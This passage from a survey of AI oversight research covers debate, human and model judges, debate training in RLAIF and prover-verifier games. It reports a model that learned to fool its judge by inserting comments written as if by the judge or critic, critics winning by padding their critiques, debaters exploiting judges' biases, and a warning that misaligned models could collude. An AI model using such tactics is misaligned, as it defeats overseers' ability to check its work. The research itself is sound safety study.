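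Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a significant gain, neither condition held. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

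Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, only slightly better than chance. With consultancy, the change from 51.3 to 48.8 percent was not significant. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

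Debaters can also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used a biased argument in 196 of the trials in which judges explained their decisions, and the judges sided with that debater in 62 percent of those 196. Judges' accuracy ranged from 72 percent on one story to 29 percent on another.

### Debate as a training method

Most of these experiments used debates between already trained models to help a judge, but the original proposal was to train models by debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that this training made judges more accurate on questions about texts they could not see. Google DeepMind reported a larger test two years later.

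In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the fraction of eight judge votes that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining fraction.

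Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 percent. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. For tasks without an answer key, preventing the decline matters more than raising the peak by two points, because developers could not measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

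Early versions of the critic also misled the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually go wrong without such limits, but the limits may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Debate needed more training steps than the ordinary version, and the researchers have not yet shown that it works where correctness is a matter of judgment.

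Debate also relies on the two models trying to beat each other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to deceive the judge. They therefore want to start debate training before models become misaligned.

Prover-verifier training uses a similar contest to make solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. As training went on, people with limited time checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The method can therefore also produce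 a model that is good at misleading people.

Making solutions easier to check can reduce their accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite the solver's solutions. This avoided the loss of accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured how much the rewriting helps people.

### Influence without users

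There is no public evidence that any laboratory has trained a released model by debate or a prover-verifier game. Anthropic reported research on debate in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe Google DeepMind's work as research they plan to continue. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker, but the two models did not argue a question before a judge. Debate, prover-verifier training and assistance games all remain at the lowest level of use, published only.

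On a strict view, a method has no safety value until somebody uses it. The opposite view is that it can be useful earlier, by giving researchers better questions. Debate has certainly done that. Researchers used it to turn a vague worry about supervising systems more capable than their supervisors into experiments that could fail, and several did. It also still influences careers and arguments. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Irving, now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, debated such oversight with Yudkowsky in August 2026. Yudkowsky said he expected current institutions to be unable to align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

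Influence alone is weak evidence of value, because a mistaken idea can also keep researchers busy for years, and nobody knows what they would have studied instead. Results that a developer can act on are stronger evidence, and debate has begun to produce them. A developer who uses a model as a judge can now test whether a critic spots errors that the judge misses, and has some evidence that training with a critic makes the judge harder to fool. Assistance games have given developers less they can use so far. The off-switch game explains why a machine should be uncertain about its goal, but developers still have no tested way to give a language model the right kind of uncertainty and make it last.
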